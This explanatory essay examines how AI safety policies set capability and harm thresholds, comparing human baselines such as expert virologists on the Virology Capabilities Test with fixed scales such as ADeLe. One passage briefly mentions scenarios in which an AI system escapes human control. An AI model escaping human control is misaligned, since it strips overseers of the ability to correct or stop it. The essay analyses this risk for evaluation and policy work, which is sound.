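# Setting AI capability and harm thresholds: human baselines and absolute scales

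## What does it mean for an AI system to cross a threshold?

A threshold, in the safety policies of AI companies and the laws that have begun to govern them, is a level of ability, risk or harm at which somebody must act by tightening security, restricting who may use a model, or stopping work on it. A company tests a trained model and compares the results with levels it wrote down beforehand. If the model has reached one of them, certain duties apply. A level can be defined by comparison with people ("as good as a trained specialist") or as a fixed score that doesn't depend on how well people do. The same results can place a model above the specialists but below the fixed score, so whether it has crossed the threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded.

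People in the field call such a test an evaluation. Many evaluations are sets of questions with known answers. Others give the model a practical task, and some compare people working with the model to people working without it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, uses Anthropic's testing of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Any such result is closer to a lower limit on the model's capabilities than an upper one, since a more skilful user with better tools may get more out of the same model. Seven of the twelve policies METR surveyed therefore commit to drawing out the model's full capabilities during testing.

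Thresholds tie a company's duties to a model's results, rather than requiring every safeguard for every model, mostly because safeguards cost money and nobody knows when a model will first be able to do a given dangerous thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes the arrangement as "if-then": if the ability appears, the safeguard follows. Developers can then avoid paying for safeguards too early or rushing to add them too late. Writing down a limit beforehand also makes it harder for companies to find a risk acceptable once they have a product to sell, when they have strong incentives to do so.

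Governments have taken up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the point at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

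### Capability, risk and harm

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law requires some action. A harm threshold is an amount of damage, measured in deaths or money, for example, above which an outcome counts as unacceptable or triggers a duty. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

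A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm together. Older industries have used such thresholds for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

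An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose the yearly chance of a cyberattack killing more than 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000, and releasing a model raises it to 3 in 10,000. The harm threshold is the 1,000 deaths, however likely the attack is. The total risk is now 3 in 10,000. The marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to a stated starting point, is 2 in 10,000. A regulator who allows no more than 1 in 10,000 of added risk would block the release, while one who allows a total risk of 5 in 10,000 would allow it. A capability threshold would include none of these numbers. It might be "can break into a hospital's network without human help", and a model with that ability has crossed it even if nobody ever uses it to attack a hospital.

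Risk is what people ultimately care about, but ability is what evaluators can measure with any confidence. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend using risk to set the capability threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then map the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the estimated risk passes the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. (Lawmakers also use a cruder trigger, the amount of computation that went into training. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would keep that only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.)

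Companies have mostly left out the likelihood of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for expressing risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, because none of the risks it lists has a numerical probability. A capability threshold that omits these factors may be too strict if would-be attackers have no access to the model or society has strengthened its defences. It may also miss harm entirely, since a model can discriminate against people on a large scale without being especially capable.

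### Two ways to read a score

Educational testers had to decide what to compare a score with long before anyone tested a language model. Norm-referenced scores rank a test-taker against other people, while criterion-referenced scores show how much of a defined skill or body of knowledge the test-taker has. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, a retrospective from the educators' association ASCD, gives the example of a year's spelling list of 250 hard words. A pupil who correctly spells 90% of a representative sample has mastered about 90% of the list, which is a criterion-referenced result. The same pupil might be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile in a norm-referenced ranking, depending on how everyone else did.

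The distinction goes back to the American psychologist Robert Glaser. During the Second World War he tested bomber-crew trainees, and ranking them made sense because the air force had limited places and wanted the best people for them. By the late 1950s he was working on programmed instruction, in which students go through material in small steps and must get each one right before moving on. Nearly all of them ended up with nearly perfect scores, so ranking them was no longer useful. In a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, Glaser argued for judging such scores against the material itself. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) traces the term to a 1962 chapter by Glaser and David Klaus, and quotes Glaser as wanting a measure of competence that is "independent of reference to the performance of others".

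A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the task given to the model, and comparing a model's score with it is a norm-referenced reading. The baseline is species-typical if the group comes from people in general, and expert if it comes from people with training in the field. An absolute scale corresponds to a criterion-referenced reading, because its levels are set in advance and do not move when the comparison group changes. The analogy with testing pupils is imperfect in one respect, since a model, unlike a pupil, does not belong to the population that supplies the norm.

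ASCD insists that the labels apply to interpretations, not to tests, and the same is true for AI thresholds. In an invented example, experts in the field average 22 on a test of 100 hard questions, and the evaluators have set a pass mark of 60. A model that scores 45 does better than the experts but doesn't pass. On an easier test of 100 questions with the same pass mark, the experts average 90 and the model scores 80, so it passes but does worse than the experts.

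| | Hard test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 22 | 90 |
| Fixed pass mark | 60 | 60 |
| Model's score | 45 | 80 |
| Against the experts | 23 above | 10 below |
| Against the mark | fails by 15 | passes by 20 |

A company whose policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model "outperforms experts" would have to act after the hard test but not the easier one. If the policy instead set the threshold at a mark of 60, the company would have to act only after the easier test, even though the model is the same and both tests were marked correctly.

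The two readings also respond differently when the human comparison group changes. Suppose the evaluators replace their original experts on the hard test with a handful of the best specialists alive, who average 50. The model's score of 45 beat the first group but falls below the second, although the model has not changed. It still misses the mark by 15 points.

That stability has limits, though, because the meaning of a pass mark depends on the questions. A score of 60 is nearly three times the experts' score on the hard test, but two-thirds of their score on the easier one. Glass found the same problem with far simpler material. Two items on a reading test covered the same narrow skill, recognising words with the letters "ir", yet 56% of second-grade pupils got one right and 88% got the other. Using a pass mark of 60 on two tests therefore does not create an absolute scale. That also requires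 holding the tasks constant or showing what a model with a given score can do.

### Three comparisons, often run together

So far the comparison has been about capability, meaning whether a model is as good as some group of people or reaches some fixed level. Safety policies involve two further comparisons, and the literature does not always keep them separate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible baselines for marginal risk: human performance on specific tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues give much the same list. But a measurement of added risk has to start from a description of the world without the model, and human performance on a task doesn't provide one because it is a standard for judging ability.

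Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than a similar person can do without it. Its size depends on which other tools the person without the model can use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems (for example, by assuming only 2023-level technology), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. If novices complete 10% of a set of tasks with textbooks and a search engine, 25% with last year's model and 30% with the new one, the new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline and 5 over the post-AI baseline.

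Measuring uplift and measuring capability can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has crossed a threshold. On the easier test above, the model scores 10 points below the experts, but a novice who would score 30 alone gains 50 points by copying its answers. A threshold that required the model to beat the experts would miss this large change in what untrained people can do. On the hard test, the model comfortably beats the experts but may add very little risk if an equally good model is already free to download.

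The remaining choice is what to compare the harm with. A law can set a fixed limit, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, or it can compare a new system's harm with that of whatever it replaces. European transport regulation takes the second approach under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A system could do less damage than the people it replaces and still exceed a fixed limit on deaths if enough people use it.

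Not all of these comparisons can be made for every danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use historical frequencies and case studies to estimate the risk of, for example, a cyberattack in a world without language models, and then how to estimate the risk the models add. Scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no such starting point, because the danger does not exist without the system. Anyone setting a threshold for them has to decide how much total risk is tolerable. Williams and colleagues call total risk "absolute risk", but "absolute" means something different in "absolute scale". A company can measure ability on an absolute scale and still count only the marginal risk.

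### People choose the fixed levels too

Fixed marks depend on judgment too, as Glass argued through much of his monograph. He reports an experiment by Andrews and Hecht in which eight judges set the pass mark for a 180-question professional certification exam twice, using two respected methods. In the first, they grouped the questions by relevance and difficulty and estimated how often a barely qualified candidate would answer each type correctly. In the second, they crossed out the wrong answers that such a candidate should be able to reject and assumed a guess among the rest. The first method gave a pass mark of 69% and the second gave 46%. Glass estimated, using rough assumptions about the spread of scores, that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower. In the invented example, lowering the pass mark by the same 23 points would take it from 60 to 37, and the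 model that scored 45 would pass the hard test.

Some thresholds that look fixed are based on human performance. Arizona required its school leavers to reach 9.0 "grade-equivalent units" in reading, which is by definition the median score of ninth-graders in September. Meta's example of a dangerous capability, "PhD level proficiency in biology", is somewhat similar, since evaluators would have to find out what people with doctorates in biology can do before they could test for it. It is fine to derive a threshold from people in this way. If evaluators measure the group once and then freeze the number, it works as an absolute scale from then on, because later changes in the group no longer affect it.

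Glass's deeper objection is that there may be no natural place to draw the line. He compares "minimal competence" with the "minimal lethal dose", a notion that toxicologists gave up in the 1920s because no poison has a dose that kills all the animals while a slightly smaller one kills none. Dangerous ability probably has no sharp cutoff either. A model that scores 59 on a test is hardly safer than one that scores 61, and a threshold of 55 could be justified as well as one of 60. Koessler and colleagues' method of working back from an acceptable level of risk gives the choice a better basis, but somebody still has to decide what level is acceptable, and the risk estimates are themselves unreliable. A threshold can therefore be "absolute" only in the sense that it stays fixed. A company with a fixed threshold cannot turn a crossing into a near miss by comparing its model with stronger experts.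 It would have to change the threshold itself, and if the threshold is public, outsiders can see the change and ask why.

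## Which humans should a model be compared with?

A threshold of "human level" or "expert level" is only as clear as its description of the humans. Evaluators can choose from at least six groups, each suited to a different question.

| Comparison group | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Representative sample of adults | Can the model do what people in general can do? |
| Educated adults | Can it do what people can do after ordinary schooling? |
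| Practitioners | Can it do a job as well as those who do it every day? |
| Experts | Can it supply a skill that few people have? |
| Best individual | Can it do something that nobody can do alone? |
| Team | Can it replace a group whose members check each other's work? |

The choice of human baseline matters even within one profession. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols and compared them with 19 scientists who had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the scientists' consensus answers scored 54%. OpenAI's models scored below both, but a model that scored 48% would have beaten the median scientist while falling short of the consensus.

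The same problem can appear with only two people. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can build AI agents for business users, two people attempted each task. The AI system did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, but neither the AI system nor the people were consistently ahead.

Many researchers compare models with whichever people are easiest to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that human samples in AI research often consist of graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. With such samples, a claim that a model has reached "human level" mostly reflects who was available. Romero and colleagues would rather calibrate scores to the population of the whole world.

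### Google DeepMind's baseline of educated adults

Google DeepMind has made a detailed proposal for comparing AI systems with people in general. Its 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework described stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The framework covered both how capable and how general a system is, but left open how to measure its distance from human abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose a way to measure that distance in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026).

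They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. Evaluators would test a system on a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give a large sample of people the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, which would show a poor memory even in a system with excellent reasoning.

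Burnell and colleagues propose comparing models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree in American terms. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to learn how systems will cope with situations that call for adult knowledge and some schooling. Restricting the sample this way makes the baseline harder to beat, especially in countries where fewer adults have finished secondary school. Suppose a system outperforms half of the adults who finished secondary school and all of those who didn't. It would outperform 60% of all adults in a country where 80% have finished, and 85% in a country where only 30% have.

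A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered a stricter test, in which the system must equal the best score in the sample, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise as more people take part. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 people will score about 65 on average, the best of 100 about 75, and the best of 1,000 about 82. The median stays near 50 at every sample size. A laboratory could therefore make the best human score easier or harder to beat by changing the size of its sample.

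Burnell and colleagues add that even a result at the 99th percentile would call for further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. This is a serious limitation for safety thresholds. If one adult in 10,000 has some specialist skill, a representative sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who has it. A system could outperform everyone in the sample and still be far worse than the specialists. However, the framework is meant to track progress towards AGI, and the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems.

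### The Virology Capabilities Test

For dangerous capabilities, evaluators usually compare models with experts. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Each question describes a practical problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a post by SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention group that led the work, the question writers were virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and nearly six on average. SecureBio recruited many of them by email and at a virology conference. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts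 could answer with a web search, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image. It also excluded a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist a set of questions matched to their declared areas of expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on their own sets of questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which put it at the 81st percentile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, at the 75th. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio reported these results.

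Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on several biology tests and found that o3 also did about twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions, so the images do not explain the gap. *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the test, reports that the developer xAI added safeguards to its systems as a result of the comparison.

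By 2026, a model could roughly match human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) without being especially advanced or built for biology. Meta's Code World Model is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that it scored roughly level with the human experts on VCT, though no higher than other open models.

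Scores from different developers are hard to compare, however. The model card for gpt-oss gives an average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, nearly double the 22.1% on VCT. Differences in the questions or the answer format could explain the gap. Either way, "above the human baseline in virology" has meant above 40% in one document and above 22% in another.

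### Why 22% is an easier mark than it sounds

A model can outperform the average expert on VCT with only a quarter of its answers correct, a lower score than most people would imagine on reading "outperforms experts". On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields average about 70%, according to Romero and colleagues. A model would need a much higher score there for the same claim to be true.

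Much of the difference may come from the scoring. In the format that SecureBio recommends, test-takers must identify all the correct choices to get credit for a question. Suppose, for illustration, that each question has five statements to judge true or false and that mistakes are independent. Someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right (0.74^5), while someone who judges 85% correctly would get about 44% right (0.85^5). A lead of 11 percentage points per statement would therefore roughly double the score.

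The format also changes how models compare with each other. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version of the test, with one correct choice per question. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

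Comparing a score from one format with a baseline from the other is even worse. Comparing o3's 59% with the experts' 22% would put o3 about 37 points ahead, when its true lead on a common format is about 22 points. Reed and colleagues' own comparison has this problem. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human scores, so Reed and colleagues added them to Google's chart and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. They acknowledge that the virologists took a harder version of VCT than Gemini did.

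The comparison also depends on the answer key. Each answer in the key reflects agreement among a few virologists, while each person in the baseline worked alone. SecureBio concludes that single experts are worse than it expected at finding the expert consensus, and that models are good at it because their training data contain so much expert writing. The key may also contain errors, since SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it.

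Still, working virologists run successful experiments even though they average 22% on this test, so a model that scores 25% can't be dismissed as too inaccurate to help anyone. Without a model, a student whose experiment failed would ask a senior colleague, and o3 answers these questions correctly about twice as often as the colleague. But the colleague can also look at the equipment, try again and ask somebody else. The test measures none of this, so equal scores don't imply equal ability in a laboratory.

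A policy triggered when a model outperforms the median expert would have applied from Gemini 1.5 Pro onwards, but one triggered by a fixed score of 60% would not have applied to o3, which fell 16 points short in the harder format and one point short in the easier one.

### Sampling, time, tools and pay

Evaluators can raise or lower a human baseline without changing the profession they recruit from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. Its items on human baselines also serve as a checklist of what can go wrong. Under the standard, a company should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should also report their scores with a measure of uncertainty, any differences between their test and the model's, how much time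 they had, what tools they could use and what motivated them to do well.

Small samples give imprecise baselines. In a made-up example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues give 15 experts a mean score of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Evaluators couldn't confidently say whether a model that scored 55% or 70% was better or worse than such experts.

Selection can bias a baseline even when the sample is large. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and timed them on the same kinds of problem. Only the 495 successful attempts, out of 733, counted towards the human times. This makes sense for estimating how long a correct solution takes, but people who would have needed much longer may have given up, which would exclude their times.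 *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses only the five fastest people to solve each problem on a website of mathematical puzzles. This makes tasks look shorter than they would for an ordinary competent solver, so a model that completes one gets credit for less human work.

Time limits can favour either the humans or the model. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI system with the average contestant and the average gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where even the average contestant is an unusually skilled programmer. The contestants had five hours for three problems, while the system gave one response per run. The biosecurity test *ABC-Bench* (2026) asked people to spend no more than five hours on each challenge. If a challenge takes a specialist two days, the human score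 under that limit would be near zero. A model that passed would have shown that it was faster than the specialist, which may well matter, but not that it was more skilled.

Tools are harder to standardise. Participants in *ABC-Bench* could use the internet but not AI, and the organisers asked those hired through a freelancing site to turn on screen capture as a check. In *AppSci-Bench*, people could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, so its human baseline includes a capable AI system. It is unclear whether the baseline in the Project Euler study also includes AI, because the problems appeared between May 2025 and April 2026 and some of the fastest solvers may have used it. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people whatever tools the AI system will have. That makes the comparison fair, but a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching if both people and the AI system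 can look things up.

*ABC-Bench* paid people when they completed each challenge, and the amount didn't depend on how long they took. This gave them no reason to lie about their hours, but also little reason to check their work once it was good enough to submit. In STREAM's example, people earn $200 an hour plus bonuses of up to $200 for high scores, which rewards care.

SecureBio's announcement of VCT omits some of the items on this checklist. It explains how the virologists' questions matched their specialties, but not how many virologists took the test, how long they had or what they could consult. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the virologists' 22% score reflects what a specialist knows offhand or what one can work out in an afternoon.

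A human baseline that is too low makes a model look more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this will happen if the people tested lack time, tools or motivation. A baseline that is too high can make a model look safer than it is, because developers can conclude from a score below the experts' that the model hasn't reached the threshold for a dangerous capability. Suppose a model scores 45%, while experts score 40% in an hour and 50% in a day. The developer can truthfully report either that its model beats the experts or that it doesn't. Developers should therefore have to choose the people and the conditions before they see the model's score.

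### Doing without a human pass rate

If so many choices affect a human baseline, perhaps evaluators would do better without one. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) argues for this and presents MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which an AI agent must build a financial spreadsheet from scratch. An agent passes a task if its final answers are correct and its workbook breaks only a few of the 129 criteria of good practice, such as keeping fixed numbers out of formulas. The best agent passes 16% of the tasks.

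Their main reason for giving no human pass rate is that the standard should come from what the work requires. A bank needs a spreadsheet that is correct and that others can maintain, even if many of its analysts fall short of this. They add that a human rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and that there is no obviously right choice for any of these. Measuring it would also be expensive, since each task would need several qualified people and the hardest would take an estimated 33 hours. By contrast, *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating AI benchmarks, awards full points for human performance only to benchmarks that report it and explain how they measured it. The only exception is for tasks that people cannot do.

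Poeltl and colleagues are right that a criterion-referenced mark like theirs doesn't need a human pass rate to be a standard. But the variation they describe is a reason to report a baseline's conditions rather than omit the baseline. They make similar choices themselves when they estimate build times for a modeller with at least three years' experience.

They also need to show that people can meet the standard. As evidence, they say that each criterion graded by their AI judge has a model solution that satisfies it, "modified where necessary", and that the top agents pass some tasks. This shows that each criterion can be met and that some tasks can be passed, but not how often a working professional would meet enough of the criteria at once to pass in the time available.

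That gap matters when they conclude that agents are "still far from delivering professional spreadsheets". An agent that passed 16% of the tasks would be far behind professionals who passed 90%, but nearly level with professionals who passed 20%. The 16% pass rate does show that the agents' spreadsheets mostly fall short of the written standard, which may be enough for a bank deciding whether to use one unchecked.

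Thresholds for ordinary work can be based on what the work requires. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent is what an attack requires, which evaluators rarely know. If they knew that an attacker needed 60% on some test to succeed, they could set the threshold at 60% and ignore virologists' scores. Without that knowledge, testing people whose real-world skill is known is one of the few ways to find out what a score means in practice, so human baselines are more valuable in biosecurity than for spreadsheet work.

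### Do typical people matter when the danger comes from attackers?

A species-typical baseline seems a poor guide to danger. Somebody trying to build a biological weapon is unlikely to resemble the average adult, and may have years of training or the backing of a state. Most adults know almost no virology, so a model can surpass them without being useful to anyone who intends harm. Models would cross a threshold set at the average adult's level very early, and it would then be no help in identifying which later models are more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that human tests should often simulate the conditions of potential attackers, which points to recruiting people with similar skills and resources.

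One reason to compare a model with typical people is that there are so many of them. McCaslin and colleagues note that in many of the scenarios that worry biosecurity specialists, a model acts as a "capability multiplier" that lets inexperienced people do what only trained experts could do before. In a hypothetical population of a million adults, suppose 100 are virologists and one person in 100,000, whatever their profession, wants to cause mass harm. The expected number who are both willing and trained is 0.001. If a model gave everyone the virologists' skills, it would be 10. The real increase would be far smaller, because answering questions is only part of the skill and some people who want to cause harm will seek training anyway. But a company that looked only at experts would overlook the people whose abilities had changed most.

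One objection is that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask the right questions. SecureBio concedes that asking for detailed help with an experiment takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck. It adds that VCT covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. This is plausible, but a written test can't show how many beginners would reach those problems.

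Many potential attackers would start with no more skill than ordinary people. That is a reason to measure what ordinary people can do without the model, but not to treat a model as dangerous once it outperforms them. For a specialised skill, comparing the model with experts is a better test of whether it can supply what novices lack. A company might also test people in between, such as science graduates with no training in virology, who are more likely than the average adult to put good advice to use.

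Typical people are a more suitable comparison group when they are the potential victims, as in fraud and manipulation. A model does not need rare scientific knowledge to deceive them. The abilities of a representative sample of adults, including how well they detect deception, are directly relevant to how much harm a model could do.

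## Can capability be measured on a fixed scale?

How a model compares with people depends on which people are chosen, so several research groups have tried to build scales whose levels stay the same whoever takes the test. ADeLe grades questions by the abilities they demand. METR's time horizon grades tasks by how long they take skilled people. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The units of the first two still depend on comparisons with people, while the index compares models with each other. None of the scales specifies which level is dangerous, though some would make it easier to do so.

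### What the numbers allow a threshold to say

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, a mineral at 9 scratches one at 8, but the numbers don't measure how much harder it is. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one amount twice another. Celsius has no true zero, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

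| Scale | What its numbers support | A threshold it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | "Act at level 3 or above" |
| Interval | Order and differences | "Act within 10 points of the dangerous level" |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | "Act at half the dangerous level" |

A simple threshold only requires the levels to be in order. If level 3 keeps its meaning, a company can tell whether a model has reached it without knowing whether the step from 2 to 3 is as big as the step from 3 to 4. Safety margins and forecasts also require steps of known size. Without that, a company that starts preparing when a model reaches level 2 can't know how much room it has left, and a forecaster can't tell how far the model is from level 3.

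Percentages on a test do not measure ability on a ratio scale. Although 60 correct answers are exactly twice 30, somebody who gets six questions right is not 50% better at mathematics than somebody who gets four. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this problem affects every popular measure of AI progress, and that a higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better.

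### ADeLe: grading the questions

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts by rating the demands of each question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to work through. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5+" and gives three example questions per level.

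OpenAI's model GPT-4o then used the rubrics to grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the paper's authors graded a sample by hand, and their consensus matched GPT-4o's grades well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

To measure a model's ability on one rubric, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions rated at least as high on that rubric as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% to near 0% as questions get harder. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural-science knowledge.

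Its average score on those questions was 62%. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, the average would drop below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3. This is an advantage over a fixed pass mark, which corresponds to a different level of ability on each test.

The definition of the levels depends on human performance. Zhou and colleagues noticed that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l of their knowledge scale, which runs roughly from elementary school to graduate study. They adopted this pattern as a rule of thumb for all the rubrics. They also give a formal rule, which sets a question's level as the "highest number" l such that at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people include someone who answers correctly.

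The word "highest" must be a mistake. A larger group is always more likely to include someone who knows the answer, so if groups of 100 are big enough, all larger groups are too, and there is no highest number. The rule makes sense if the level is the lowest such number, which corresponds to the smallest group that is big enough. For example, if 2% of people can answer a question, a group of 10 has an 18% chance of including one of them and a group of 100 has an 87% chance. A group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one, so the question is at level 3.

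So an ADeLe level describes how rare success is among people. That rarity is mostly assumed, because Zhou and colleagues set the levels using education statistics and their own judgment rather than by putting the questions to groups of 1,000 people. Still, a model's result depends only on its own answers, so testing a different set of experts or adding other models to the comparison does not change it.

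Zhou and colleagues call ADeLe a ratio scale, on which a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. Level 0 means no demand, which is a sensible zero. But they explain doubling the level as halving the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure), and their own curves don't behave that way. On a logistic curve that passes 50% at level 4.3, the log-odds are proportional to the distance below 4.3. That distance is 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, so doubling the level cuts the log-odds to about an eighth.

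There is good evidence that the levels carry information. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate from a question's levels whether a given model would answer it correctly, then tested it on benchmarks it had not been trained on. Given one question that the model had answered correctly and one that it had not, the predictor ranked them in the right order about 75% of the time. A fine-tuned language model scored 69%, and guessing would give 50%. But the predictor was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort questions by whether a level is above or below a cut-off. It would do just as well if the levels were numbered 0, 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000, so its success supports the order of the levels but not their spacing.

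### Recalibrating ADeLe to the world's population

Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, have tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. They define a question's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If p is 2% and B is 10, L is about 1.7. A question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Unlike the percentiles that Google DeepMind proposes, this scale spreads out the top of the range, so that skills found in one person in 1,000 and one in 10,000 are a full level apart.

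The 2% question is at level 3 under ADeLe's formal rule and at about 2.7 under the rule of thumb. All three versions rank questions in the same order. But a model that could just manage such questions would cross a "level 2" threshold under either of the original rules and fall short of it under the new formula, so a policy that used these levels would have to specify the version.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world on these questions, so Romero and colleagues use language models to extrapolate from the people who took each test to humanity as a whole. They start from published results on five sets of questions, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, a public collection of reasoning tests called ICAR, and a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. The language model receives the question and its answer, a description of the people tested,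 and their success rate. It then estimates what share of the world's population would answer correctly, taking into account factors such as age, access to education, and forgetting after school.

To check the method, the researchers gave five language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants or those from one country, and asked them to estimate the full sample's success rate, which was already known. On ICAR, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, which has more varied content and covers many countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their estimates correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7.

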